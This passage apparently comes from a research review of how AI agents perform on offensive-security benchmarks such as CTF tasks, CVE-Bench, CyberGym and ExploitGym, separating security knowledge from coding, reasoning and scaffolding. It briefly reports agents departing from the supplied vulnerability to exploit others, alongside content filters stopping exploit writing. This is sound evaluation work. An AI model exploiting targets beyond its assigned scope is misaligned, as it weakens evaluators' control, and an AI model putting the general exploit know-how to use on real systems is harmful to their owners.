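| CTFAgent without retrieval | 76 | 59 | 78% |
| CTFAgent without the better environment | 69 | 61 | 88% |

The baseline agent failed 61 tasks, and in 52 of them it never identified the right flaw. CTFAgent solved 34 more tasks than the baseline and identified the flaw in 34 more. Each agent found the flaw but still failed in 9 tasks. With GPT-4-Turbo, then, the main obstacle was identifying the flaw.

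Ji and colleagues' figures suggest that the environment mainly helped the agent find flaws, although the paper says it mainly helped with exploiting them. Without the environment, the agent identified the flaw in 13 fewer tasks but was almost as likely to finish once it had done so. This may be because a model can spot flaws more easily in code that a good decompiler has made readable. The paper also says that retrieval helped with both finding and exploiting flaws. Without retrieval, the agent identified the flaw in only 6 fewer tasks but became less likely to finish. Each version attempted each task once, so differences of a few tasks could be chance.

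An agent that can't open a file will not find the flaw in it, so failing to identify a flaw doesn't necessarily show a lack of knowledge. Still, these results do not fit an agent that usually knows exactly what to attack but fails to carry out the attack.

### Exam scores beside hacking scores

In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) make the broadest version of the claim that models know more than they can do. They combined existing exams and hacking tasks with new ones, and reported success rates of about 70% on security knowledge but 20–40% in attack-and-defence contests. They work for Alias Robotics, which developed two of the models compared, alias0 and alias1.

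In an attack-and-defence contest, two teams receive identical flawed systems, and each must repair its own and break into the other's. In these contests, each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, and matches lasted 20 minutes. Each match produced ten results from ten machines.

The 20–40% figures are win rates, so they can't be compared with exam scores as a measure of ability. GPT-5 beat alias1 on four machines, lost on two and tied on four. Claude Sonnet 4 beat alias1 on two, lost on three and tied on five. If 40% of results are ties, two equally good teams will each win 30% on average, whether they are beginners or experts. The match records do show weakness directly, because the agents captured few flags and often broke their own services while defending them. The test also measured only what an agent can do in 20 minutes.

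Comparing exams with ordinary hacking tasks is more informative. Scores are percentages, and the range tasks here are much smaller than AISI's 32-step network.

| Model | CyberMetric exam | SecEval exam | Cybench tasks | Cyber ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alias1 | 89 | 72 | 31 | 50 |
| alias0 | 88 | 78 | 14 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 87 | 70 | 28 | 60 |
| Qwen3-32B | 88 | 71 | 10 | not given |

The four models scored within two points of each other on CyberMetric, but the best model on Cybench solved three times as many tasks as the worst. The model with the highest SecEval score, alias0, came third on Cybench. In this group, exam scores would not have helped anyone choose a model for an attack.

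Sanz-Gómez and colleagues describe alias1 as having better reasoning than alias0. Its exam results were no better overall, but it solved more than twice as many of the 35 Cybench tasks they used, roughly 11 against 5. Chance may account for some of that gain.

In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) compared Nova Premier with its predecessor, Nova Pro. Nova Premier did clearly better on a collection of public security questions, but its solve rate on 40 public CTF tasks did not rise. They take this as evidence that having more declarative knowledge, meaning knowledge that can be stated, did not make the model better at attacking.

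Judging by the logs from Krishna and colleagues, the flat solve rate may have another cause. On a task that supplied a damaged RSA key, Nova Premier planned how to rebuild the key but never did the arithmetic. On a task about unsafe loading of stored Python objects, it worked out the approach, but content filters stopped it before it could write the exploit. Krishna and colleagues attribute several unfinished attempts to the model's safety training. The flat solve rate could therefore mean that Nova Premier was no better at attacking than Nova Pro, or that it was better but its safeguards held it back. They also counted only tasks solved in a single response, which left little room to recover from a mistake.

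In the same evaluation, Nova Premier gained 2 percentage points on exam questions about hazardous biology and 14 points on a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures. So knowledge scores do not always rise faster than procedural ones, even when comparing the same two models.

Alias1 solved only 6 of 27 robot-hacking tasks. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues attribute this to a lack of training material on robot software and protocols, which would make it a failure of knowledge. They did not test this explanation, but it is consistent with the CyberCertBench results, where models did well on general concepts and poorly on specialised detail. A high average on a general exam is weak evidence that a model knows the facts an unusual target requires.

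### Agents that attack the right flaw and still fail

In *Watching Agents Work*, Koyalwar audited the logs of more recent models for the security company ProjectDiscovery to see what the agents knew when they failed. Koyalwar gave the agents 54 flawed websites without source code or hints, and with little instruction beyond telling them to attack. Underhill (2026) reported the findings that August in *BSides 2026*.

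After reading 54 failed runs by hand, Koyalwar concludes that "the bottleneck is getting from knowing to doing." In 46 of them, or 85%, the agent had attacked the right flaw but couldn't finish exploiting it. Only one run clearly failed because the agent didn't find the flaw. One agent named the vulnerability and the technique for exploiting it three times in forty turns, but did something else each time. Another worked out the whole attack but failed because it hadn't encoded an ampersand in a web form. A third read the correct host name in a configuration file, then sent 24 requests in a row to the wrong one.

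GPT-4-Turbo had shown nearly the opposite pattern in the InterCode-CTF baseline, where 85% of failures came before the agent had identified the flaw. The main obstacle may have moved from recognising flaws to exploiting them as models improved. But the tasks also differ. Koyalwar's were all websites, where a few familiar types of flaw account for many attacks, so an agent that tries those types will often find the right one. InterCode-CTF covers six categories and includes compiled programs that a model must first make readable.

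Whether Koyalwar's cases are failures of knowledge also depends on what counts as knowledge. Failing to encode an ampersand could be a slip or a gap in procedural knowledge, the type models did worst on in CSEBenchmark. Sending requests to the wrong host looks more like a failure to keep track of information.

Koyalwar cautions that a model that knows what to do and still fails may lack the ability to carry it out, or may have the ability but fail because of poor elicitation or bad luck. He tried two ways of measuring how many failures were of each kind, and the results differed by a factor of about five. He has not separated the two kinds, and he treats all his solve rates as minimum estimates.

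The evidence about what models knew is also uneven, because open-weight models print their reasoning while the closed models provided only summaries that left out most of what he needed. He does not mention a second reader who classified the failures independently.

Success is also an unreliable sign of knowledge. Half of the successful runs left the designers' intended path, and 27% used a different exploit. In six challenges, the agent could get the flag without exploiting anything, in one case by making an ordinary purchase.

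### How much of the gap comes from the tests?

Exam scores and solve rates are not on a common scale, and the gap between them depends on which exam and which tasks a researcher chooses. In CAIBench, alias1 scored 89% on CyberMetric and 31% on Cybench, a gap of 58 points. The same model scored 72% on SecEval and 67% on a set of 23 mostly basic CTF tasks, a gap of 5 points.

Hacking tasks also require several pieces of knowledge at once. Suppose a task needs six separate pieces, and a model has an 85% chance of knowing each and applies what it knows perfectly. Its chance of success is 0.85⁶, or about 38%. If a model scores 70% on an exam, or 60% after correcting for guessing, its chance on a task that needs only three pieces is 0.6³, or about 22%. Results like those in CAIBench could therefore arise even if models had no difficulty applying what they know. Real agents can look things up and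 try again, so this calculation shows only that subtracting one score from the other can be misleading.

Saturated exams can also hide a relation between security knowledge and hacking ability. When all the models score between 87% and 89% on an exam, their scores vary too little to predict their hacking results. The models in the CAIBench table all know a good deal of general security, and a group that included much weaker models might show a clear relation between exam and hacking scores. Keppler and colleagues tried to restore some variation by removing every question that at least two of three small models answered correctly, which eliminated about half of the certificate questions. The top models' scores fell little, but the smallest model shown dropped from 62% to 18%.

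The log in which an agent names a technique three times and never uses it is evidence that doesn't depend on comparing exam scores. Such logs show that an agent can know a technique and fail to use it in the same run, but they don't show how often this happens across all kinds of attack. To measure the gap directly, researchers could question a model on the facts that one task requires and then have it attempt that task. Ji and colleagues had the material for this, since their questions came from solved tasks, but they tested CTFAgent on other benchmarks.

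### The strongest models of 2026

Some models can now complete long attacks, so the general picture of models that pass exams but fail at such attacks is out of date. Claude Mythos Preview has completed AISI's 32-step range, and GPT-6 Astra has completed the harder Zero Energy range. Kimi K3, the best open-weight model that Koyalwar tested, solved 45 of 54 websites (83%). This is close to the best score on CSEBenchmark, but the two percentages, like the earlier ones, are not comparable.

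Some 2026 models still have a narrower gap between knowing and doing. When they fail, they have usually attacked the right flaw first. Koyalwar's audit supports this for Kimi K3, three other open-weight models and Anthropic's models up to Claude Opus 4.8, but only for attacks on websites. In one model family, the smaller version solved 32 websites and the larger one 26. Keppler and colleagues found in their certificate exams that larger models tend to know more, so greater knowledge probably did not decide that result. The difference of six websites is not much larger than the changes Koyalwar saw when he altered the scaffold.

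He could not extend the audit to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models because their safeguards blocked the work, even after he went through the company's verification process for security researchers. If those models also fail mainly after attacking the right flaw, more security facts would help them little on this kind of target. If they now successfully apply almost all their security knowledge, their remaining failures could again come from gaps in that knowledge, such as the industrial standards and vendor-specific details on which earlier models scored worst.

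## What do coding, mathematics and tool use contribute?

When an agent attacks the right flaw and still fails, the cause may be a mathematical error, a program that crashed or clumsy tool use rather than a lack of security knowledge. Researchers have tested these general abilities by comparing recall with mathematical reasoning in one field, giving models more room to reason, and running the same model in different scaffolds.

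### Mathematics in cryptography

Cryptography relies on mathematics more than most parts of security do. *AICrypto* (Wang, Liu et al., 2025) tested 17 models on cryptography. Its 135 multiple-choice questions test recall of basic concepts, and its 150 CTF tasks test whether a model can apply what it knows. In a typical CTF task, the agent receives the source code and output of a flawed encryption program and has to recover the original message. The 30 proof problems, taken from unpublished university coursework, test mathematical reasoning. One requires proving that a newly constructed function is as hard to reverse as the function it was built from.

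In the CTF tasks, the agent could take up to 100 actions and had Python, the mathematics package SageMath and a factoring program. A task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, and each model's proof score was the best of three runs. Two language models graded the proofs using a marking scheme written by experts, and their scores had a 0.90 correlation with human graders' scores.

| Candidate | Multiple choice | CTF tasks | Proofs |
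|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 56% | 85% |
| o3, high reasoning effort | just under 96% | 54% | 83% |
| Human experts | 92% | 81% | 94% |

The human scores come from three strong groups: doctoral students who could consult a textbook, the top ten entrants in each competition (for 100 of the 150 tasks), and the students with the five best marks in each exam or assignment. The two models scored slightly higher than the experts on multiple-choice questions but at least 25 points lower on CTF tasks.

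The models differed little in recall. Doubao-seed-1.6 had the lowest multiple-choice score, 84.4%, but solved 39 CTF tasks, more than twice as many as DeepSeek-V3. At its default setting, o3 had the highest multiple-choice score, with three errors in 135 questions, but solved seven fewer CTF tasks than o3 at high effort.

Models did well on CTF tasks with a well-known weakness. In one, a program encrypts the same message m twice with the same RSA modulus n but different exponents, 71 and 101, to produce c₁ = m⁷¹ and c₂ = m¹⁰¹ modulo n. The extended Euclidean algorithm gives 37 × 71 − 26 × 101 = 1, so c₁³⁷ × c₂⁻²⁶ = m modulo n. An agent that recognises the weakness needs only this routine calculation, and o3 at high effort wrote a script that did it.

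Models struggled with lattice problems, which require more advanced mathematics and some creativity. Wang, Liu and colleagues found several kinds of error in the failed attempts. For example, GPT-4.1 calculated the remainder of 44² divided by 187 as 65, when it is 66. This happened in the multiple-choice test, where models had no tools. A single line of Python would have prevented the error, so an agent that can write code doesn't need to be good at arithmetic.

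Code helps less with conceptual mistakes. In one task, o3 confused arithmetic modulo a prime p with arithmetic modulo p − 1. The two are easy to mix up because the powers of a number modulo p repeat every p − 1 steps. Modulo 7, for example, 3⁸ equals 3² because the exponents differ by 6. If an agent reduces its exponents modulo 7 instead of modulo 6, Python will run the calculation as written and return the wrong answer.

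Other agents made mistakes that more recall would not have prevented. They knew attacks but didn't check whether they applied. On one task, a model kept trying standard factoring methods and never examined how the task's letter substitution had linked two encrypted messages. On another, o4-mini used an attack that works only if the secret number has few ones in binary, without checking whether it did.

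Mathematical reasoning therefore seems to matter most when no familiar attack fits, but AICrypto can't show how much of the CTF gap it explains. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lower on CTF tasks than on proofs, which could reflect harder mathematics, weaker programming or trouble with long tasks.

Contamination is also hard to rule out. Official solutions to 85 of the CTF tasks are online. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 47% of those tasks and 68% of the rest, and nearly every other model also did worse on tasks with published solutions. Wang, Liu and colleagues conclude that contamination has not meaningfully raised the scores. But organisers may be more likely to publish solutions to hard tasks, in which case the models could have benefited from the solutions and still scored lower on those tasks.

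AICrypto appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. That version uses GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro to grade proofs, but the models it tests date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the gap it reports between models and human experts may be out of date.

### Extended reasoning

Many models can write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. AICrypto allows seven comparisons between more and less reasoning on the same 150 CTF tasks.

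| Models compared | Solved with less reasoning | Solved with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| o3, default and high effort | 74 | 81 |
| o4-mini, default and high effort | 51 | 69 |
| o3-mini, default and high effort | 46 | 52 |
| Doubao-seed-1.6, without and with thinking | 39 | 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without and with thinking | 47 | 45 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with thinking | 43 | 42 |
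| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 18 | 44 |

Wang, Liu and colleagues write that more reasoning effort consistently improved results, but their counts show no gain for Claude. This may be because they limited Claude to 4,000 tokens for thinking, while OpenAI's reasoning models could write up to 65,535 tokens per response. The Claude results are therefore weak evidence about the effect of long reasoning.

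Differences of six or seven tasks could be chance, but those for o4-mini and DeepSeek are less likely to be. The count and percentage printed for DeepSeek-V3 disagree slightly, but the gap is large with either figure. That gap reflects R1's extra training as well as its longer reasoning. On the CSEBenchmark exam, R1 did no better than V3. The two studies may not have used the same releases, but together they suggest that training a model to reason can greatly improve its hacking without improving its recall of security facts.

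*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) gave agents only a command line and Python for the Cybench tasks, and they solved more when they could use more computation. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no point at which extra computation stopped helping agents on AISI's ranges. But agents can use extra computation for more commands and attempts as well as for reasoning, so these gains can't all be credited to reasoning.

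### Reading code and debugging it

Finding a flaw in source code mostly requires reading the code. Suppose an online shop's program multiplies the price of an item by the quantity a customer enters. A reviewer has to trace the quantity from the web form to the calculation and work out what values it could take. If nothing rejects a quantity of −1, the shop will owe the customer money. A programmer looking for ordinary bugs would notice the same missing check.

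Building an exploit resembles debugging. The first version often fails, and the agent has to work out why from an error message or an unexpected reply, change something and try again. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) list debugging and hypothesis testing among the skills CTF tasks require. They add that the tasks use many of the same skills as automated program analysis and repair.

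*Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) argues that much of attacking a website is ordinary programming. An agent can write a script that sends requests, tries variations in a loop and searches the replies for a pattern. The script's variables also store what the agent has learned, which reduces the need for a separate memory system.

Security tasks resemble ordinary programming less when the agent has no source code. According to *NYU CTF Bench* (2024), solving tasks without aids such as code comments or design diagrams takes a lot of domain-specific knowledge and guesswork.

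### Ordinary coding agents as attackers

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses. Dhakal and colleagues at Kroda Labs tested how well general coding agents could do this without scaffolding designed for security. Palisade Research had already tried plain agents on InterCode-CTF in 2024, but the models of that time are long out of date.

In one test, the coding agents Codex, OpenCode and Pi attempted XBOW, a public benchmark of 104 deliberately flawed web applications. All three used the same model, GPT-5, with their default instructions and a limit of 75 cents per task. Each run had a new random flag so that the model could not submit one it had memorised. Codex solved 70 tasks in each of two passes. OpenCode solved 57 and 54, and Pi solved 58 and 46.

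Dhakal and colleagues then compared Codex with the published scores of two specialised systems that used the same or nearly the same models. MAPTA divides the work among agents that coordinate, attack and validate. PentestGPT V2 adds 38 tools, a memory, a knowledge base and a method for searching possible attacks.

| Model | Codex, average of two passes | Codex, solved in either pass | Specialised system |
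|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.3% | 77.9% | MAPTA, 76.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.8% | 88.5% | PentestGPT V2, 85.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 95.2% | none with this model |

The specialised systems scored 5 to 10 points higher than an average Codex pass, while replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.5 in the same scaffold added 25 points. GPT-5.5 had a higher spending limit, but it still solved 89 tasks for 75 cents or less each and used fewer tokens in total than GPT-5. MAPTA's design saved money, at about 21 cents per task compared with 27 cents for Codex with GPT-5.

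These comparisons are approximate. Dhakal and colleagues did not run MAPTA or PentestGPT V2 themselves, and about 40 of the 104 applications needed repairs before they would work. Codex's results also varied from run to run. It solved 70 tasks in each of the two GPT-5 passes, but only 59 tasks were solved in both.

The results show that an agent can attack simple web applications well without a scaffold built for security. They do not show that coding skill is enough, because GPT-5 also has security knowledge, and GPT-5.5 may know more about security as well as being better at programming. XBOW is also public, so the models may have seen its challenges in training.

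Agents do less well when an attack requires a longer chain of steps. Al-Kaswan and colleagues tested agents that write short Python programs to attack ten virtual machines, and gave partial credit for reaching checkpoints. The best of ten models completed 35% of the checkpoints on average. The agents did best on common types of challenge, and worst when they had to find an unusual route or adapt over a long attack. The researchers excluded the most expensive models, so their results may understate what the strongest agents can do.

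### One model in several scaffolds

If the same model scores higher in one scaffold than in another, the difference can't come from knowledge stored in the model. It may come from how well the scaffold lets the model use tools and keep track of its work. *Cyber Model Arena*, from the cloud-security vendor Wiz, compares models and coding agents on 257 security challenges. According to *Introducing AI Cyber Model Arena*, each agent used its own built-in tools and had access to the same security software. The table shows overall scores for three of the models, counting the best of three attempts at each challenge.

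| Model | Claude Code | Gemini CLI | Codex | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.6% | 26.2% | not tested | 36.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.7% | 47.0% | not tested | 15.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.6% | 7.2% | 24.3% | 12.2% |

Wiz's *The AI Offensive Security Benchmark* reports that each model did best in its own developer's agent. Gemini CLI averaged 39.9% with Google's models and 18.8% with others, while Claude Code averaged 37.5% with Anthropic's models and 28.5% with others. This may be because developers design their agents around their own models or train the models to use those agents' tools. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues also found in CAIBench that matching the scaffold to the model matters.

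Wiz says that changing the agent can move a model's score by more than 40 percentage points. The largest difference in overall scores is about 31 points, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The larger differences are in individual categories, some of which have only about 20 challenges.

The effect also depends on the task. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 49.4% at identifying vulnerabilities in source code when run in Claude Code, but 15.1% in OpenCode. On web CTF tasks, it scored 41.9% in both. The model's security knowledge was the same throughout, so it can't explain the gap on source code. One possibility is that the agents differ in how well they help a model search through many files.

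In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) ran one model, alias2-mini, in five scaffolds on 33 Cybench tasks. Most of them work for Alias Robotics, which has a commercial interest in such systems. The general coding agents Claude Code and Codex each solved 15 tasks, while CAI, a framework designed for security, solved 7.

This does not prove that security-specific scaffolds are worse. CAI stopped after $10 or 100 turns, which may have ended attempts that would have succeeded. It issued 386 commands across all the tasks, while Claude Code issued 8,370. A language model had repeatedly rewritten another scaffold, GCAI, to do better on Cybench tasks. GCAI solved only 10, but these included two that Claude Code, Codex and CAI had all failed to solve.

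Claude Code, Codex, GCAI and CAI solved 17 different tasks between them when run separately, and 19 when they ran at the same time and shared their findings. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that a combination of scaffolds works best, but a difference of two tasks could be due to chance. Four scaffolds also get four attempts at each task, so a single scaffold would probably gain some of the same advantage if it tried four times.

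### Settings within a scaffold

Results can also change when the model and scaffold stay the same. *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (Shao, Rani and colleagues, 2026) used 50 CTF tasks to test different settings of D-CIPHER, a scaffold in which a planning agent directs other agents to carry out the work. The settings included temperature, which controls how often a model chooses something other than the most likely next word, and top-p, which excludes the least likely words.

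Claude Sonnet 4 solved 38 tasks with the default settings, including a temperature and top-p of 1, and fewer when Shao and colleagues changed any of them. At lower top-p values, it solved around 32 to 34. GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks when its responses were limited to 4,096 tokens, but only 10 when the researchers doubled the limit.

The paper suggests that more randomness helps Claude explore, but Claude's best result for every setting came from the same run, which used the default configuration. If that run was lucky, the defaults would look best in every comparison.

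The choice of model mattered more than the settings. In the same scaffold, models solved between 4 tasks (Llama 4 Maverick) and 38 (Claude Sonnet 4). Problems dividing the work between agents were among the less common causes of failure. However, Shao and colleagues tested only one scaffold, so they can't tell whether several agents worked better than one.

They also had a language model judge why attempts failed. The most common explanation was a gap in knowledge, followed by failure to develop an exploit. Yet the model's scores for the agents' skills point to trouble carrying out the attack. Failed attempts scored much lower than successful ones on exploitation and adaptability, but similarly on understanding of the vulnerability.

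### When a scaffold supplies knowledge

A scaffold can supply security knowledge as well as better tools. Suppose its instructions tell the agent to check whether RSA keys share a prime. A model that didn't know about this weakness could now solve the task in the first section, even though its tool use had not improved. If the scaffold also had a better terminal, a higher score wouldn't show whether the terminal or the advice had helped.

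Tools can also supply security knowledge that an agent lacks. A vulnerability scanner, for example, has its designers' knowledge of flaws built in. *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks* reports that switching from Ubuntu, a general-purpose operating system, to Kali Linux with more than 100 penetration-testing tools raised success by 9.5 percentage points. The gain may have come from time saved on installation, knowledge built into the tools, or hints in the tools' names about what to try. Dhakal and colleagues also ran their coding agents on Kali, so even those agents had some specialised help.

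*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that evaluators should provide security-specific tools, such as program analysers, because a command line alone is less useful for measuring cyber skills. That makes sense for estimating what a well-equipped attacker could do. But if the analyser finds the flaw, we learn less about whether the model could have found it by reading the code.

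Ji and colleagues' CTFAgent experiment shows how knowledge and tools can overlap. Compared with the baseline scaffold, the agent solved 22 more tasks with the retrieval system alone, 20 more with the better working environment alone, and 34 more with both. The combined gain was smaller than the sum of the separate gains, 42, which suggests that either one was enough for some tasks. The experiment also doesn't fully separate knowledge from tools, because the better environment included hints about common mistakes with tools.

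Adding security advice to a prompt does not always help. Dhakal and colleagues tested two versions of a security-specific prompt on Codex with GPT-5, which had averaged 70 solved tasks per pass with its default instructions. It averaged 61 with a detailed task prompt and 64 with a system-level security prompt, and both cost more to run. With only two passes for each prompt, the size of the drop is uncertain, but there was no sign of an improvement.

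GPT-5 may already have had the information in the prompts, or the extra instructions may have interfered with how Codex normally works. CTFAgent, by contrast, gave an older model information chosen for the task. A prompt that doesn't raise a model's score therefore doesn't show that security knowledge is unimportant, since the model may already have that knowledge.

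## How can a test vary one component while holding the others fixed?

Two models can differ in many ways at once. The newer one usually knows more about security and is also better at coding, planning and using tools. Evaluators can learn more by keeping the model fixed and changing the task. They can give the agent a plan or knowledge it may lack, start it partway through an attack, or pair each security task with an ordinary programming task that is equally hard to code.

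### Supplying the knowledge

The simplest experiment runs the same agent on the same target with and without some piece of information. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) does this with 40 web applications that have critical-rated flaws from the CVE list, a public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. In the zero-day setting, the agent receives the application's address and eight possible goals, such as reading a secret database table or logging in as the administrator. It succeeds if it reaches any one of them. In the one-day setting, the agent also receives the published description of the flaw. All 40 flaws were already public, so "zero-day" means only that the evaluators don't give the agent this description. A model may still remember the flaw from its training.

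The description made little difference. *CyberEvolver* (2026), which collects results on these tasks, lists best scores of 10% (four of 40 tasks) without the description and 12.5% (five of 40) with it, apparently with five attempts at each task. For what appear to be single attempts, it lists 8% without the description and 7% with it.

The older experiment by Fang and colleagues (2024), which Khurana and Jain cited, found a far larger difference, 87% with a description against 7% without one. Its models are long out of date, and its vulnerabilities and agents differed from those in CVE-Bench, so the two studies don't show how the value of a description has changed.

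Descriptions also vary in how much they reveal. One in CVE-Bench describes a WordPress plugin that lacks a permission check in "multiple functions", without naming the functions or explaining how to reach them. Zhu and colleagues located the flaw by studying the published patch, which the agents did not receive.

In the one-day setting, the choice of agent mattered more. With five attempts per task, the Cybench agent solved 2.5% of the tasks, while a team of agents with tools such as sqlmap, which automates a common attack on databases, solved 13%. Both had the description, but sqlmap has security knowledge built into it, so this comparison doesn't isolate general competence either.

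Grading errors can be much larger than effects of this size. *CyberEvolver* cites an audit of CVE-Bench in which the best one-day score for database attacks fell from about 57.5% to 12.5% after the benchmark's developers fixed its grading.

In *CyberGym*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) divided the information more finely. Their 1,507 tasks come from past vulnerabilities in 188 software projects. The agent has to write an input that crashes the flawed version of a program but not the repaired version.

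| Level | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| 0 | The source code before the repair |
| 1 | The same, plus a description of the vulnerability |
| 2 | The same, plus a record of which functions were running when the program crashed |
| 3 | The same, plus the repair and the repaired source code |

Level 1 is the standard test. The difference between levels 0 and 1 estimates the value of knowing what the flaw is, and level 2 adds its exact location. The steps overlap, though, because level 1 descriptions already include the flaw's type, cause and approximate location.

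*AgentCyberRange* (2026) has similar levels for attacks on websites and on internal networks. For networks, the agent receives only an entry point at the first level, a map of the network at the next, and the specific vulnerabilities along with hints at the last. If an agent did much better at the last level, nobody could tell whether knowing the vulnerabilities or having the hints had helped.

All of this information concerns one specific target. Even a security expert would have to search for the function that contains an undiscovered flaw. So when a description raises an agent's score, the result shows mainly that the search was hard. To test whether the agent lacks knowledge of the field, evaluators have to supply general material, such as a reference library on types of flaws and how to use tools, and leave the search to the agent.

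Retrieval systems come closer to varying security knowledge alone. The one in CTFAgent drew on write-ups of old competition tasks. CRAKEN (Shao and colleagues, 2025) can also consult a security knowledge base as it works. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions CRAKEN among methods meant to reduce low-level mistakes, such as wrong memory offsets and faulty tool calls. If a knowledge base prevents such mistakes, a higher score may reflect better execution as well as added knowledge.

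### Supplying the plan

Cybench's subtasks give the agent a plan in the form of a series of questions, so it doesn't have to decide what to investigate or in which order. Evaluators can run each task with and without the questions and compare how often the agent captures the flag. A large gain with the questions would suggest that poor planning had limited the agent's performance.

The questions can also contain facts, such as the name of the flawed file in MOTP. A more careful version might tell the agent to find the code that checks the one-time password and look for an input it handles wrongly, but even that reveals that the check is flawed.

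*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gives agents advice with almost no security content. Its 41 tasks use past flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and each agent has 300 turns. In the coached version, the scaffold prompts the agent to submit what it has after 50 turns without a submission, to focus on its most promising work after using 75% of its turns, and to continue if it stops early.

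GPT-5.5 built at least one working component of an exploit for 13 of the flaws without coaching and for 22 with it. The coaching messages contained no new information about V8, so GPT-5.5 must already have had the knowledge needed for at least nine more flaws than it managed alone, or been able to work it out. It reached 20 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. Each figure is the best of three runs.

Coaching doesn't help every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 flaws without coaching and 8 with it, although about three times as many of its coached runs ended early because the connection to the model failed. Coaching also keeps agents working longer, so some of GPT-5.5's gain may have come from persistence. The average cost of a GPT-5.5 run rose from $51 to $67 with coaching.

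### Starting partway through an attack

An agent that can't find a flaw usually scores zero, even if it could have exploited the flaw once told about it. Yu and colleagues therefore tested finding and exploiting separately on 70 web vulnerabilities. The agent first had to identify the vulnerability by its CVE number. If it failed, the evaluators told it the right number and let it attempt the exploit. They ran the whole test with and without a knowledge base that included exploit templates.

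The table shows results for five agents, all using Gemini 3 Pro, on 50 of the vulnerabilities.

| Agent | Identified, no knowledge base | Exploited, no knowledge base | Identified, with knowledge base | Exploited, with knowledge base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hexstrike-AI | 54% | 66% | 90% | 90% |
| CyberStrikeAI | 58% | 58% | 86% | 80% |
| RedAmon | 56% | 58% | 86% | 74% |
| Decepticon | 48% | 48% | 88% | 70% |
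| NeuroSploit | 52% | 54% | 84% | 62% |

Yu and colleagues count 51 runs without the knowledge base in which an agent failed to identify the vulnerability but exploited it after learning the answer. An ordinary test would have recorded these as failures. If they all belong to the 250 runs in the table, the agents exploited the vulnerability in 142 runs but had identified it themselves in only 91 of those. An ordinary test would then have given an average score of 36% instead of 57%.

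Identification rose to between 84% and 90% when the agents had the knowledge base, which suggests that they had lacked knowledge. The paper attributes the missed identifications mainly to the agents' trouble with long, untidy scan results, but the scans were presumably just as untidy when the agents had the knowledge base. Still, knowing what to look for also makes a long scan easier to read. Naming a CVE number is also partly a test of memory, because an agent can recognise and exploit a type of flaw without knowing its number.

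The exploit templates also showed agents how to carry out an attack, so the knowledge base supplied much of the plan. Yu and colleagues suggest that future tests reveal only the vulnerable page, the input field and the general type of flaw.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can exploit a vulnerability without requiring it to find one. For each of 898 past vulnerabilities, the agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and must build an exploit that runs code the agent has no permission to run. By default, it doesn't see the fix. Evaluators can withhold each item separately, which would let them measure how much the description or the triggering input helps, but the published results don't include that comparison.

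Agents don't always keep to the stage that the evaluators chose. Claude Mythos Preview captured the flag in 226 tasks within two hours, but it used the supplied vulnerability in only 157 of them. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags and used the supplied vulnerability for 120. Usually, an agent that departed from the task had found a more useful vulnerability nearby. Less often, it had judged the supplied one useless and searched for another. Wang, Schiller and colleagues therefore count a success only if a language model that reads the agent's log classifies the exploit as using the intended vulnerability. They tested two such judges on 58 expert-labelled logs, and one matched the labels on all 58 and the other on 56.

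ExploitGym also lets evaluators turn a program's standard defences on or off. Turning them on adds an obstacle without changing the flaw. With the defences on, Mythos Preview repeated 45 of its 157 successes and GPT-5.5 repeated 21 of its 120.

Anthropic's exploit-development tests include ExploitGym, ExploitBench and SCONE-bench. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview ran its own code inside V8 for 21 of the 41 ExploitBench flaws, counting runs with and without coaching. In ExploitBench the agent receives the repair, so it can find the flawed lines largely by reading what the developers changed. In SCONE-bench, which tests smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer digital money), the agent has to find the flaw as well as exploit it, so the score combines both stages.

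Testing exploitation alone removes the search for vulnerabilities, but it doesn't separate security knowledge from general competence. An agent that attacks a browser engine needs detailed knowledge of how exploits manipulate memory, and it also has to debug its own code for hours. A low score could come from a lack of that knowledge or from poor debugging.

### Matching each task with an ordinary one

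Evaluators could also give a model two sets of tasks that require equal programming skill, with only one set also requiring security knowledge. Suppose a model solves 60% of the ordinary tasks and 30% of the security tasks, and its successor solves 80% and 50%. Both scores rose by 20 points, which suggests a general improvement. If the successor had solved 60% and 50%, the improvement would have been specific to security.

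It is unclear whether anyone has varied one component while holding the others fixed. CVE-Bench, CyberGym, ExploitGym and ExploitBench contain only security tasks. Wang, Shi and colleagues come closest when they compare CyberGym with SWE-bench and SWT-bench, which test ordinary software engineering. In SWT-bench, an agent receives source code and a report of an ordinary bug, and must write a test that checks whether a repair works. A CyberGym agent does something similar for a vulnerability.

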